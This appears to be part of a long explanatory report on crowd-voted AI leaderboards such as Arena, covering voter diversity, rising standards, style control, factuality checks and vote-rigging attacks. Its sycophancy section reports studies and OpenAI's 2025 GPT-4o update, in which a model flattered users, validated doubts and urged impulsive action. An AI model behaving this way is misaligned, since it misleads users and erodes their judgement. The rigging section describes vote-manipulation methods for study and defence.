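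To build such lists, the algorithm picks a few models that suit many voters, identifies the voters they don't suit, and picks more models for them, repeating until the list is full. Each voter has to make several comparisons, roughly in proportion to the length of the list, and the site has to choose them based on that voter's earlier answers. This is a lot for visitors who cast fewer than four votes on average. The method can't simply be run on Arena's old votes. It also assumes that each person has one fixed ranking of the models, although the same visitor may prefer one model for code and another for poetry.

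The mathematical guarantee is weak for short lists. For a list of *k* models, it limits the share of voters who would rather have a model left off the list to about 16/*k*, which is below 100% only when the list has more than 16 models. Building a full ranking from such lists raises the limit at least fourfold.

The method did much better than that in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues simulated voters whose tastes clustered around Arena's rankings for 20 categories of prompt. When voters within each cluster were very similar, the Bradley–Terry ranking broke the rule for both the top four and the top five. When they varied moderately, it broke the rule only for the top five. It followed the rule when they varied a lot, and the new rankings followed it every time. The problem could plausibly occur on Arena, but the simulation can't show that clusters of like-minded voters exist, because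 it assumed them.

Moondra and colleagues looked for such clusters in about 89,000 real votes and concluded that the clusters divide by language. Grok 4 ranked in the top five overall but last of 52 models on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. They also found six models that together suited twice as many votes as the overall top six.

Some of their evidence is less alarming than it looks. They report that 72% of decisive votes are offset by an opposite vote on the same pair of models, but this would happen if the average pairing split 64% to 36%, which could easily occur without opposing groups of voters. They also ranked models for groups with as few as 50 votes, which is too few to order dozens of models reliably. Language groups differed more than random groups, so language probably matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

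### Voters who become harder to please

Voters' standards can also change over time. Chen and colleagues studied this with 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that stayed the same, such as dated versions that a company had promised not to update. If people judge the same two models more harshly in August than in May, a change in the models can't be the reason.

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17% overall, and for the same pair of models it rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

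Harder questions don't fully explain the rise, because the share still rose by 1.3 points a month on easy English prompts. New voters were fussier than the early enthusiasts, but that doesn't fully explain it either, because the share also rose by 1.9 points a month among votes from the same identifier. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as they got used to better AI. This is the most likely explanation, although the log has no prompt text, so they couldn't hold the exact questions fixed. Voters may also have become better at spotting flaws, without expecting more.

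The monthly figure may not hold over long periods. Most pairs were on the site together for only a few months, and among those that overlapped for at least six months, the rise was 1.1 points a month. The data also end in August 2024, before the first thinking models came out.

People still agreed about which model was better, since the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change in 2024. Rising standards therefore shouldn't affect the order of models much, but they could affect the gaps between them. Chen and colleagues count "both are bad" as half a win for each model in their own ratings. If 64% of votes pick a winner and the stronger model gets two-thirds of those, it leads by about 75 points. If another 8% of all votes then shift from picking a winner to "both are bad", the lead shrinks to about 66 points, even though neither model has changed.

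The effect is much larger for anyone who uses these votes to track progress. An average model on Arena in August 2024 had an expected score of 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 19.4% of battles at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end. Someone who saw only those rejection rates would conclude that AI hadn't improved.

More recent figures do show improvement. AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026) summarises a talk given that year by Arena's Peter Gostev, who counted only battles between the top 25 models. In these battles, the share of "both are bad" votes fell from 17–20% before thinking models arrived to about 9%. If voters' standards kept rising during those years, the models improved by more than this fall suggests.

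Chen and colleagues propose keeping some unchanged models on the site as a reference. When they estimated the monthly drift from other models' battles and subtracted it, the average rise for an unchanged model fell from 1.4 points a month to 0.2.

### Panels that match a population

Researchers can recruit voters and weight their answers to match a population instead of relying on volunteers. Suppose a model wins 60% of votes among people under 55 and 45% among older people. It wins 59% overall if 7% of voters are 55 or older, as on Scale AI's site, but 55% if a third are. The difference is 28 points on Arena's scale, slightly more than the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026.

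Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, ran HUMAINE, the largest study of this kind. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. The researchers recruited them by age, ethnicity and political affiliation and weighted the results to census figures. Each participant chose a topic, sent at least three messages to two unnamed models at once, and then judged the models on four qualities and overall.

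The panel talked about different things from Arena's visitors. Health was the most common subject at 13%, followed by sports, technology and cooking. Only 2.4% of conversations were requests for technical assistance.

Even so, the panel and the volunteers both ranked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first. It had a 96% probability of being the best model in HUMAINE, and it led Arena's votes from mid-2025 in Moondra and colleagues' analysis. The two groups differed more below first place. The next three in HUMAINE were DeepSeek-V3, Mistral's Magistral Medium and Grok 4, while the rest of Arena's top five were two other versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3. The two studies covered different sets of models, so we can't compare the lists place by place. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked only 13th on HELM, a collection of academic tests, so on this model at least, the two crowds were closer to each other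 than to HELM.

In September 2025, the top two models among Scale AI's users were different, with OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat first and Claude Opus 4.1 second. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been first there too before Scale AI adjusted for length, formatting and loading time.

Age divided HUMAINE's panel the most. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it fell from second in the younger group to tenth in the older one. A site whose voters are mostly young would rank a model like this higher than the public as a whole would. But Prolific, which sells access to representative panels, acknowledges in *HUMAINE*, its account of an earlier round with 27 models, that such differences were too small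 to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

Weighting corrects only for the traits the researchers measured. HUMAINE didn't weight by education or experience with AI, and people who sign up for paid online studies may be unusual in other ways. HUMAINE also paid its participants, drew them from a different set of countries and used longer conversations than Arena, so we can't attribute every difference in the rankings to the mix of voters.

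Using a representative panel did not make every quality measurable either. A chat about cooking, for example, rarely tests a model's ethics. When asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, participants chose "tie" 65% of the time, compared with 10% when asked to pick an overall winner.

Panels are also expensive. Participants earned £9 an hour and took about 15 minutes per comparison, so the study's roughly 24,000 comparisons would have cost about £54,000 in pay alone. At that rate, matching the 27,000 votes that one leading model collects on Arena would cost about £61,000.

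### The case for volunteers

Arena's defenders argue that people with real tasks are the right judges of whether a model is useful. In July 2024 the programmer Simon Willison quoted the journalist Benj Edwards, who thought benchmarks didn't capture the subjective experience of using a chatbot and considered blind comparison a better way to judge new models.

Gostev makes a similar argument. A test designer can examine only a narrow slice of people's work, while visitors test models on whatever they care about. Once models can answer every question on a benchmark, it can no longer separate them, but people can still prefer one good answer to another. Some requirements are also hard to write down. When Gostev used AI models to build video games, the results were recognisably games, but he found them incoherent and dull, and knew of no benchmark that would have detected this.

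This is a good argument for tasks where the user decides what counts as success. If someone asks for a joke and doesn't laugh, no expert can show that it was funny. The argument is much less convincing for medical or legal questions, where a satisfied user may still have been misled.

A census-weighted panel also wouldn't necessarily produce a more useful ranking. Many adults rarely use AI, and their preferences may be a poor guide for people who use it all day. A software company choosing a coding assistant may learn more from Arena's volunteers, because a quarter of their prompts are about code. A hospital choosing a chatbot for elderly patients would do better to look at the preferences of the over-55s in HUMAINE.

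## Do votes favour style over truth, and can the score be corrected?

Voters tend to prefer answers that are long, neatly formatted and friendly. This matters mainly because they often can't spot errors. Arena offers two corrections. Style control estimates how presentation affects votes and removes that effect from the score. A factuality ranking, added in July 2026, checks whether the claims in the answers are true.

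### How style control works

On Scale AI's voting site, an answer that was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. (A token is a word or part of a word, and ties presumably account for the other 13%.) But this doesn't tell us how much voters like length, since better models may also write longer answers. A fairer test would take battles between the same two models and check whether each does better when it writes more than usual.

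Style control does roughly this. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it in August 2024, when the research group LMSYS ran Arena. For each battle, the software counts four features of each answer: its tokens, headers, bold passages and lists. It then works out the relative difference for each feature:

z = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02. The software rescales these differences so that one unit is one standard deviation (a typical difference between two answers), and adds them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

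P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − g₁z₁ − g₂z₂ − g₃z₃ − g₄z₄))

It estimates the strengths *a* and *b* together with the four style weights, *g₁* to *g₄*, which are the same for every model and every voter. The adjusted score uses only the strengths, so it predicts which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

In 2024 LMSYS estimated weights of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If two models were equally strong, the one whose answer was a standard deviation longer would win 56% of votes, equivalent to a 43-point lead. The same difference in bold text would be equivalent to a lead of only 3 points. However, long answers usually contain more formatting, so the regression can't cleanly separate the two effects. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111 and for bold to 0.056.

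### Longer answers and more citations

Other researchers have since run similar regressions. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) put the weight for length at 0.238, almost the same as the year before. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on models that search the web and cite their sources. *SciArena* (2025) reports the weight among researchers who compared answers to scientific questions.

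| Votes | Weight for length | Share won by an answer one standard deviation longer | Equivalent lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 0.249 | 56% | 43 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2025 | 0.238 | 56% | 41 |
| Search Arena, all questions | 0.334 | 58% | 58 |
| Search Arena, simple factual questions | 0.156 | 54% | 27 |
| SciArena | 0.141 | 54% | 24 |

These effects are modest for a single vote, but most are larger than the 26-point gap between first and tenth place in November 2026.

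Citations also win votes, even when they are irrelevant. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. The weight was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. This is probably the clearest sign that an answer can win by looking well supported, and many voters may never open the links.

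Researchers seem less easily swayed by style. According to *SciArena*, they preferred citations that matched the claims. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the site's comparisons, with votes from 102 researchers. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, although drawing on a wider range of sources raised its chances by 1.8 points. Length had no significant effect, but their analysis also adjusted for how much each answer contained that the other didn't, so longer answers may do well elsewhere partly because they contain more information.

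### Formatting on a French site

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is the largest recent study of formatting. It covers about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Arena, and measures each answer as it stood when the user voted.

One standard deviation more bold text went with 19% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for the other formatting and for which models wrote the answers. For two equal models, that means winning 54% of votes instead of 50%. When the researchers also included length and language, the effect of bold fell to 11%. A more varied vocabulary raised the odds by 17%, and length by only 8%. (They used absolute differences in length and formatting instead of relative ones, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Arena's.)

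In the same full analysis, bold text raised the odds by 16% when people voted after a single question, but by only 3% when they voted after two or more. People may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a model's work, or users who choose to continue may already differ from those who stop. The site's operators acknowledge in *compar:IA* (2026) that some users may not read both answers carefully.

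A model can rank lower because its answers appear in plain text. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often sent answers to Scale AI without the markup that produces headings and bold type, and Scale AI displayed them unchanged. Adjusting for formatting moved o3 from ninth place to fifth.

### Which models moved

In 2024, style control moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. These changes matched what many users had been saying. Their comments were part of the reason for the exercise, and LMSYS opened its post by asking why GPT-4o mini did so well and Claude so badly.

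In 2025, LMArena added emoji and tone to the list of features, using a language model to label the tone of each answer. Grok 3 fell, as did the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for the site, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of battles, but that figure is not adjusted for which models wrote them. The regression weights for tone were small, from −0.043 for negative answers to 0.029 for very positive ones.

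Tone is also hard to separate from content. In LMArena's example of a "very negative" answer, a user asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model replied that this had never happened and that the question was nonsense. A more cheerful answer would have been fine as long as it still rejected the premise.

Rankings shifted much more in the French data. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control took OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

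### Is good formatting part of a good answer?

Suppose someone asks how to assemble a bookcase. One model gives numbered steps and the other puts the same instructions in one long paragraph. The numbered steps are easier to follow, so a voter who prefers them isn't making a mistake. Style control would still remove part of that preference from the score. Arena itself now says "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do".

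Style control can also remove credit that has nothing to do with style. It assumes that, once we know which models are competing, nothing else affects both an answer's style and its quality. But LMSYS pointed out that step-by-step reasoning makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Refusals cause a similar problem, since they are usually short and may lose because they don't help. In both cases, the regression attributes the result to length, so it overestimates how much voters care about length and takes too many points from models that write long answers.

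Using a single weight for length across all questions will overcorrect some answers and undercorrect others. On Search Arena, length mattered less than half as much for simple factual questions as it did overall.

If style control mostly removed bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Across 38 models, the rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after adjusting for length and language as well. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven capability measures they tried. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the seven comparisons share many of the same models, so the results don't show that the adjustment makes the ranking worse, but they give no reason to think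 it makes it better. The index data didn't include GPT-5.3, so they can't be used to check its jump to first place.

A site could settle much of this by showing the same answers to all voters, formatted for half of them and in plain text for the other half, and comparing the votes. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending them. In the meantime, Zilinskas and colleagues suggest publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. This seems sensible, since a model that ranks third in both is in a much stronger position than one that ranks 47th in one and first in the other.

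### Flattery

Counting headers won't show whether a model is sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users or agrees with them when they are wrong.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return for similar advice. The sycophantic replies also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. In the live chats, their belief that they were right was 25% higher after talking to the sycophantic chatbot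 than after talking to the critical one.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so we can't tell whether people liked the praise or just disliked the criticism. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions to three other versions, one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one told to be mildly sycophantic, and one told to be strongly sycophantic. About 400 people discussed policy questions or got feedback on an email they had written.

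Raters judged the accurate persona less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But the sycophantic personas did no better than the default, perhaps because the default was already quite agreeable. It sided with the user's stated opinion 72% of the time on one benchmark.

In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. The accurate persona gave correct answers 82% of the time, the default 60%, and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. The participants never saw this test, so we shouldn't conclude that they knowingly preferred falsehoods. They disliked how the accurate persona treated them and had little chance to discover its benefits.

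*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the experiment closest to a vote. Each of 500 people chatted with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked one to continue with. In all, 54.6% picked the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

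*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports experiments in which trust and perceived competence rose as replies went from critical to moderately supportive, but fell when they became openly sycophantic. A developer who wanted votes would therefore probably do best with a model that agrees a little too readily, which is also harder to notice than open sycophancy.

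### The GPT-4o update

Training a model on users' approval can make it sycophantic, as OpenAI found in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

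OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

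We can't attribute the whole episode to user approval, because the thumbs data wasn't the only change and OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment. The failure of the testing is more relevant to public rankings. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, and their ratings, usage and preferences in side-by-side comparisons looked good. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and followed the user results. Comparisons much like Arena's were therefore part of the evidence for releasing a model that the company withdrew within days.

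User feedback also helped OpenAI notice the problem once everyone had the update. People may enjoy flattery in a short trial but tire of it, or see its effects, over a weekend. A blind vote on one or two answers records only the first reaction.

### Checking the claims

Arena's factuality ranking tries to measure truth directly instead of guessing at it from style. As Arena describes it, the process has five steps:

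1. Arena picks battles at random.
2. Software splits each answer into individual claims and keeps those that someone could check on the web. "The current president of the US is 82 years old" qualifies, but "the current president is doing a good job" doesn't.
3. AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities to match a set of claims with verified labels.
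4. The software averages the probabilities for each answer and turns the gap between the two averages into a "soft win", a number between 0 and 1.
5. Arena fits a single set of scores to both the human votes and the soft wins.

If the averages are *p*_A and *p*_B, then A's soft win is

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p_A − p_B)/T))

where *T* controls how much a given gap matters. Arena chooses *T* so that the soft wins vary as much as the human votes do. Since human votes are mostly all or nothing, this makes many of the soft wins fairly decisive too.

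To combine the two, Arena minimises a composite loss. A loss measures how badly a set of scores predicts the results, so minimising it amounts to the maximum-likelihood fitting described earlier. With the default weight of 25%, and leaving out a small penalty for extreme scores, it is

total loss = 0.75 × loss on human votes + 0.25 × loss on soft wins

Suppose a visitor asks about the Eiffel Tower. Answer A makes four claims, and the agents give them probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.30, for an average of 0.80. Answer B makes two claims, at 0.97 and 0.93, for an average of 0.95. If *T* is 0.05, B gets a soft win of 0.95 and A gets 0.05. The visitor doesn't notice A's error and votes for A, the more detailed answer. If this battle counted equally in both parts of the loss, A would get 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.05, or about 0.76 of a win.

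Suppose B had made no checkable claims. If A's claims are true on the whole, the battle counts as a tie for factuality, so A's one bad claim hurts it less than it did against a careful opponent. If A's claims are false on the whole, A loses. If neither answer makes a claim, only the human vote counts. A model that never makes a claim therefore can't lose on factuality, and Arena relies on voters to penalise it for being useless.

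The 25% weight can reverse a small lead much more easily than a large one. If A wins 60% of votes against B but its soft wins average 0.40, its combined share is 55% and its lead shrinks from 70 points to 35. A would lose the lead only if its soft wins averaged less than 0.20. But a model that wins just 51% of votes falls behind if its soft wins average less than 0.47. Arena says the weight is high enough to keep unfactual models from topping the leaderboard, which is plausible mainly because votes between the top models are so evenly split.

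### What Arena found

Arena checked more than 2 million claims, about 1.3 million from 130,000 ordinary text battles and the rest from 40,000 battles between models with web search. Text answers contained an average of five checkable claims, and 87% of the claims were true. Answers with search contained nearly ten claims on average, and 89% were true. If errors were spread evenly, about half of all five-claim text answers would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in the worst answers, so the real share is likely to be lower, though still large.

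Models that people preferred were only slightly more factual on average. Arena calls the correlation weak and positive, and describes the two measures as largely independent. A high vote-based score is therefore a poor guide to how often a model's claims are true. Voters may still care about the truth. A detailed answer gives a model more opportunities to make mistakes, and voters may reasonably accept a small error to get a lot of useful information.

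As Arena raised the weight on factuality, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models (whose developer Arena now lists as SpaceXAI) rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Many open models, though not Mistral Medium 3.5, also fell, but by less. Only OpenAI's main models had become more factual with each release. Google's most factual models were still the older Gemini 2.5 series, although voters preferred its newer ones.

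### How far to trust the correction

The factuality scores depend on AI agents that can make mistakes. Random mistakes would mostly blur the differences between models, and a large sample helps reduce that effect. Systematic mistakes would be worse. If the agents tend to doubt true claims about obscure subjects, for example, they will penalise models that go into more detail. Calibration makes the probabilities right on average, but doesn't guarantee they are equally accurate for every model or topic.

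Averaging the claims also favours cautious answers. With *T* at 0.05, an answer with ten claims averaging 0.90 would get 0.14 of a win against an answer with one safe claim at 0.99. Arena concedes in *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) that its checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what people find most useful.

The agents also can't detect many falsehoods. About a quarter of text battles contain no checkable claims. In the rest, the agents can't verify a model's claim to have run tests, which is one of Arena's own examples, or check whether a user was right to stop speaking to his sister. A model could get a perfect factuality score while giving the kind of advice that made people less willing to apologise in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

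Most visitors won't see the correction, because it is off by default and they have to find it in the leaderboard's filters. They also can't change the 25% weight, which Arena chose as a compromise. There is no correct value. Someone who wants help with a wedding speech might set it near zero, while someone checking a drug's side effects might want it close to 100%. Arena has published charts of how the scores change with the weight. Separate columns for preference and factuality would let readers choose their own balance and see whether a model ranks high because people like it or because its claims are true.

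## Can voters rig a leaderboard, and can the count be protected?

Voters can probably rig a leaderboard if nothing stops them. In simulations, researchers have moved models up Arena's leaderboard by one to 20 places, using between a few hundred and 20,000 dishonest votes. But these simulations all used recorded votes, and none of the studies discussed here documents a case of someone rigging a live AI leaderboard.

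Developers have a reason to rig a leaderboard because a high rank helps them win customers and investors. People who bet on the ranking have a reason too. Polymarket Explorer's *Will xAI have the best AI model on October 31* reports that 1,636 people traded about $240,000 on that question in 2025 on Polymarket, a site for betting on future events. The outcome depended on which company's model had the highest Arena score at noon on October 31. Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* describes a similar bet in 2026 that also depended on Arena's leaderboard.

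A bettor can profit from a lead that is far too small to show which model is better. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led by 2 points. About 160 extra losses to similarly strong opponents would have erased that lead if Arena had counted them all.

### Recognising an anonymous model

Arena protects its count mainly by hiding the models' names from voters. Someone who wants to promote a model has to know when it is on the screen, so this works only if voters can't recognise a model from its answers.

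In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested ways to identify which of 22 models wrote an answer. (This team is different from the Huang and colleagues who deleted votes, and it included Arena's Angelopoulos.) Asking "Who are you?" revealed the model's name or maker more than 90% of the time, but Arena discards votes when an answer reveals the model's identity. Simple software that looked only at which words an answer contained was harder to block. It cost about $440 to build and, with well-chosen prompts, could distinguish most models' answers from other models' with more than 95% accuracy.

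That accuracy is less impressive on a real leaderboard. The researchers tested the software on equal numbers of answers from the target model and from other models, but with 129 models on the site, each appears in only about 1.5% of battles. In 1,000 battles, software with a 5% error rate would spot the target about 15 times and raise about 50 false alarms. The attacker would waste votes on the false alarms, but those votes would mostly help other models at random, so they wouldn't cancel out the useful votes.

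Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained software to identify which of 25 models had written an answer. They collected 360 answers from three models through Arena, without voting on them. The software correctly identified the model for 328 of them, including 161 of the 180 answers to prompts it hadn't seen in training.

### How many dishonest votes it takes

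Huang, Nasr and colleagues added a simulated attacker's votes to about 1.7 million recorded votes. The attacker voted for one model whenever the software seemed to identify it.

| Model | Change in rank | Dishonest votes | Battles the attacker had to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4th to 1st | 1,880 | 120,000 |
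| Llama 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The vote counts are only about 1.5% of the battles, so they seem to leave out the false alarms. The number of battles also matters, because a site can detect a visitor who starts thousands of battles but rarely votes.

Min and colleagues found that an attacker doesn't have to wait for the target model to appear. The Bradley–Terry model links all the scores through shared opponents, so a vote between two other models can raise the target by lowering one of its rivals. In their simulations, also on about 1.7 million recorded votes, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model by about 4 places if the attacker acted only when that model appeared, and by about 10 if the attacker used every battle. Even when the promoted model never appeared, it rose from 92nd to 87th or 86th.

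These simulations assumed that the attacker always knew which models were on screen. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, the software had to identify them, and the average gain was 3 to 5 places. Min and colleagues write that "hundreds" of votes can improve a ranking. That may be true for a gain of one or two places, but the 10-place gains took 20,000 votes.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues later made the method more efficient. To push a model across a chosen line in the ranking, they needed about 74 dishonest votes on average, compared with 92 for Min and colleagues' method.

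### What a leaderboard inherits from the Borda count

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, trace these weaknesses to the Borda count, an old voting rule. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. The Bradley–Terry model ranks candidates in nearly the same way, using votes on pairs. If all pairs of AI models meet equally often, their order depends only on each one's total wins, and a Borda score is also a total of wins.

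Political scientists have long known that people can exploit the Borda count. Suppose 45 of 100 voters prefer model A to model B, and 55 prefer B. With only two candidates, B wins. Then someone enters model C, which A's supporters rank between A and B, and B's supporters rank last. A gets two points from each of its 45 supporters and one from each of the other 55 voters, totaling 145. B gets 110 and C gets 45. A now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. If every voter judged every pair, the Bradley–Terry model would also put A first.

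Fleisig and colleagues tested three ways to exploit this on about 100,000 recorded Arena votes covering 55 models.

**Strategic voting** means voting against one's real opinion to hurt a rival. A supporter of A might vote for C over B, despite thinking B's answer is better, because B is A's main competitor. The researchers added up to 10,000 such votes. When they recalculated the scores before each vote to find the most useful choice, models rose by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. A simple fixed rule that needed almost no computing raised models by up to 15 places, but it got 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the first method. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes.

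In **strategic nomination**, someone who submits models, rather than a voter, rigs the ranking by entering extra models, like model C in the example. The researchers added ten copies of whichever existing model helped the target most, and assumed that each copy would repeat the original's results. The biggest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, but the average was under three. A site would presumably notice ten identical models. A milder version may occur without any bad intent. In the recorded votes, the presence of one family of models, such as the Claude models, moved other models by up to four places relative to each other. Deleting the same number of battles at random also shifted the rankings, which accounted for some of this movement but not all of it.

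**Strategic prompting** means asking questions that suit one model. It is the hardest of the three to call cheating, because the votes can be completely honest. The researchers found the language in which each model did best and added up to 10,000 battles in it. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with prompts in Hungarian, and Phi-3-medium rose from 46th to 32nd with prompts in Scots. As few as 500 prompts changed some models' rankings.

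I expect smaller gains from real prompting. The added battles were copies of old ones, and a language could qualify with only 20 battles. If a model had been lucky in those 20, every copy would repeat the lucky results, whereas new voters would probably like it less. Consistent with this, models tended to rise further when their best language had fewer battles. But when the researchers also sorted prompts by traits such as creativity and maths, which probably gave them larger groups, models still rose by up to 14 places.

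Combining nomination with prompting moved one model up by 45 places, though only nine models gained more than ten.

Arena's text leaderboard has far more votes than this dataset. When Fleisig and colleagues varied the number of votes, the number of dishonest votes needed grew roughly in proportion. If the same holds for the text leaderboard, which they say has more than 5 million votes, a 2% attack would take about 100,000 votes instead of 2,000. Swapping two nearly tied models would take far fewer. The main results also assume that the attacker can identify the models. The researchers' own methods identified most models with downloadable weights more than 80% of the time, but OpenAI's closed models only 40–50% of the time, where guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

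### Has anyone done it?

In a note published with Huang, Nasr and colleagues' paper in January 2025, Arena said it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. This is weak evidence that nobody had tried, because a careful attacker's votes could look like ordinary disagreement. The statement is also nearly two years old, and the rewards for a high rank have grown since then.

The simulations are equally limited as evidence about the live site. The researchers deliberately kept their experiments away from the real rankings. Their replays mostly counted every dishonest vote, whereas Arena already had bot detection, usage limits and checks for suspicious voters. The simulations therefore show that the scoring method is easy to manipulate once fake votes are counted, but not how many fake votes would get past these defences.

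Political elections provide better evidence. Fleisig and colleagues cite research documenting strategic voting and strategic nomination in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count for some elections. The same tactics seem to work much less well in Nauru, which uses a variant that gives a voter's first choice one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on.

### What the defences cost

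**Logins** make each extra identity harder to get. An attacker needs many email addresses or phone numbers, while most honest voters already have one. But Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently when they are no longer anonymous. Some may not use it at all, especially since the typical visitor votes only a few times.

**Rate limits** force attackers to use more accounts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest, as one option, setting the limit at the median user's number of queries. About half of honest users would reach that limit. It would also discard many votes from enthusiasts, which might not be entirely bad, given how much influence they have.

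**Requiring puzzles or fresh prompts** raises an attacker's cost per action. A CAPTCHA, a test for telling people from bots, costs attackers a small fee each time and inconveniences everyone else. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated that if repeated prompts weren't counted, an attacker would have to spend about $2.20 to prepare each new one. Taking Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first would then cost about $450,000 instead of $440. But Min and colleagues' software recognised models even on prompts that were new to it, so this defence may be much cheaper to beat than estimated. It would also discard votes from people who happen to ask common questions.

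**Detecting odd voters** means comparing each person's votes with those expected from an ordinary voter. At the threshold the researchers used, about 1% of honest voters would look suspicious by chance. People with unusual tastes or needs would be at greater risk, and removing them would make the leaderboard less representative. Attackers can hide by following the public ranking whenever their own model isn't involved. A site could catch them by publishing slightly wrong scores and looking for voters who follow the errors, but this would make the leaderboard less accurate for every reader.

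Min and colleagues tried discarding surprising votes instead of suspicious voters. Their strictest filter removed any win by a model whose opponent had more than a 70% chance of winning. The best rigging strategies still moved the target model up 6 or 7 places. The filter also removes honest votes. If a model loses 25% of its battles against a weaker one, the filter deletes all of those losses, and the model appears to win every time.

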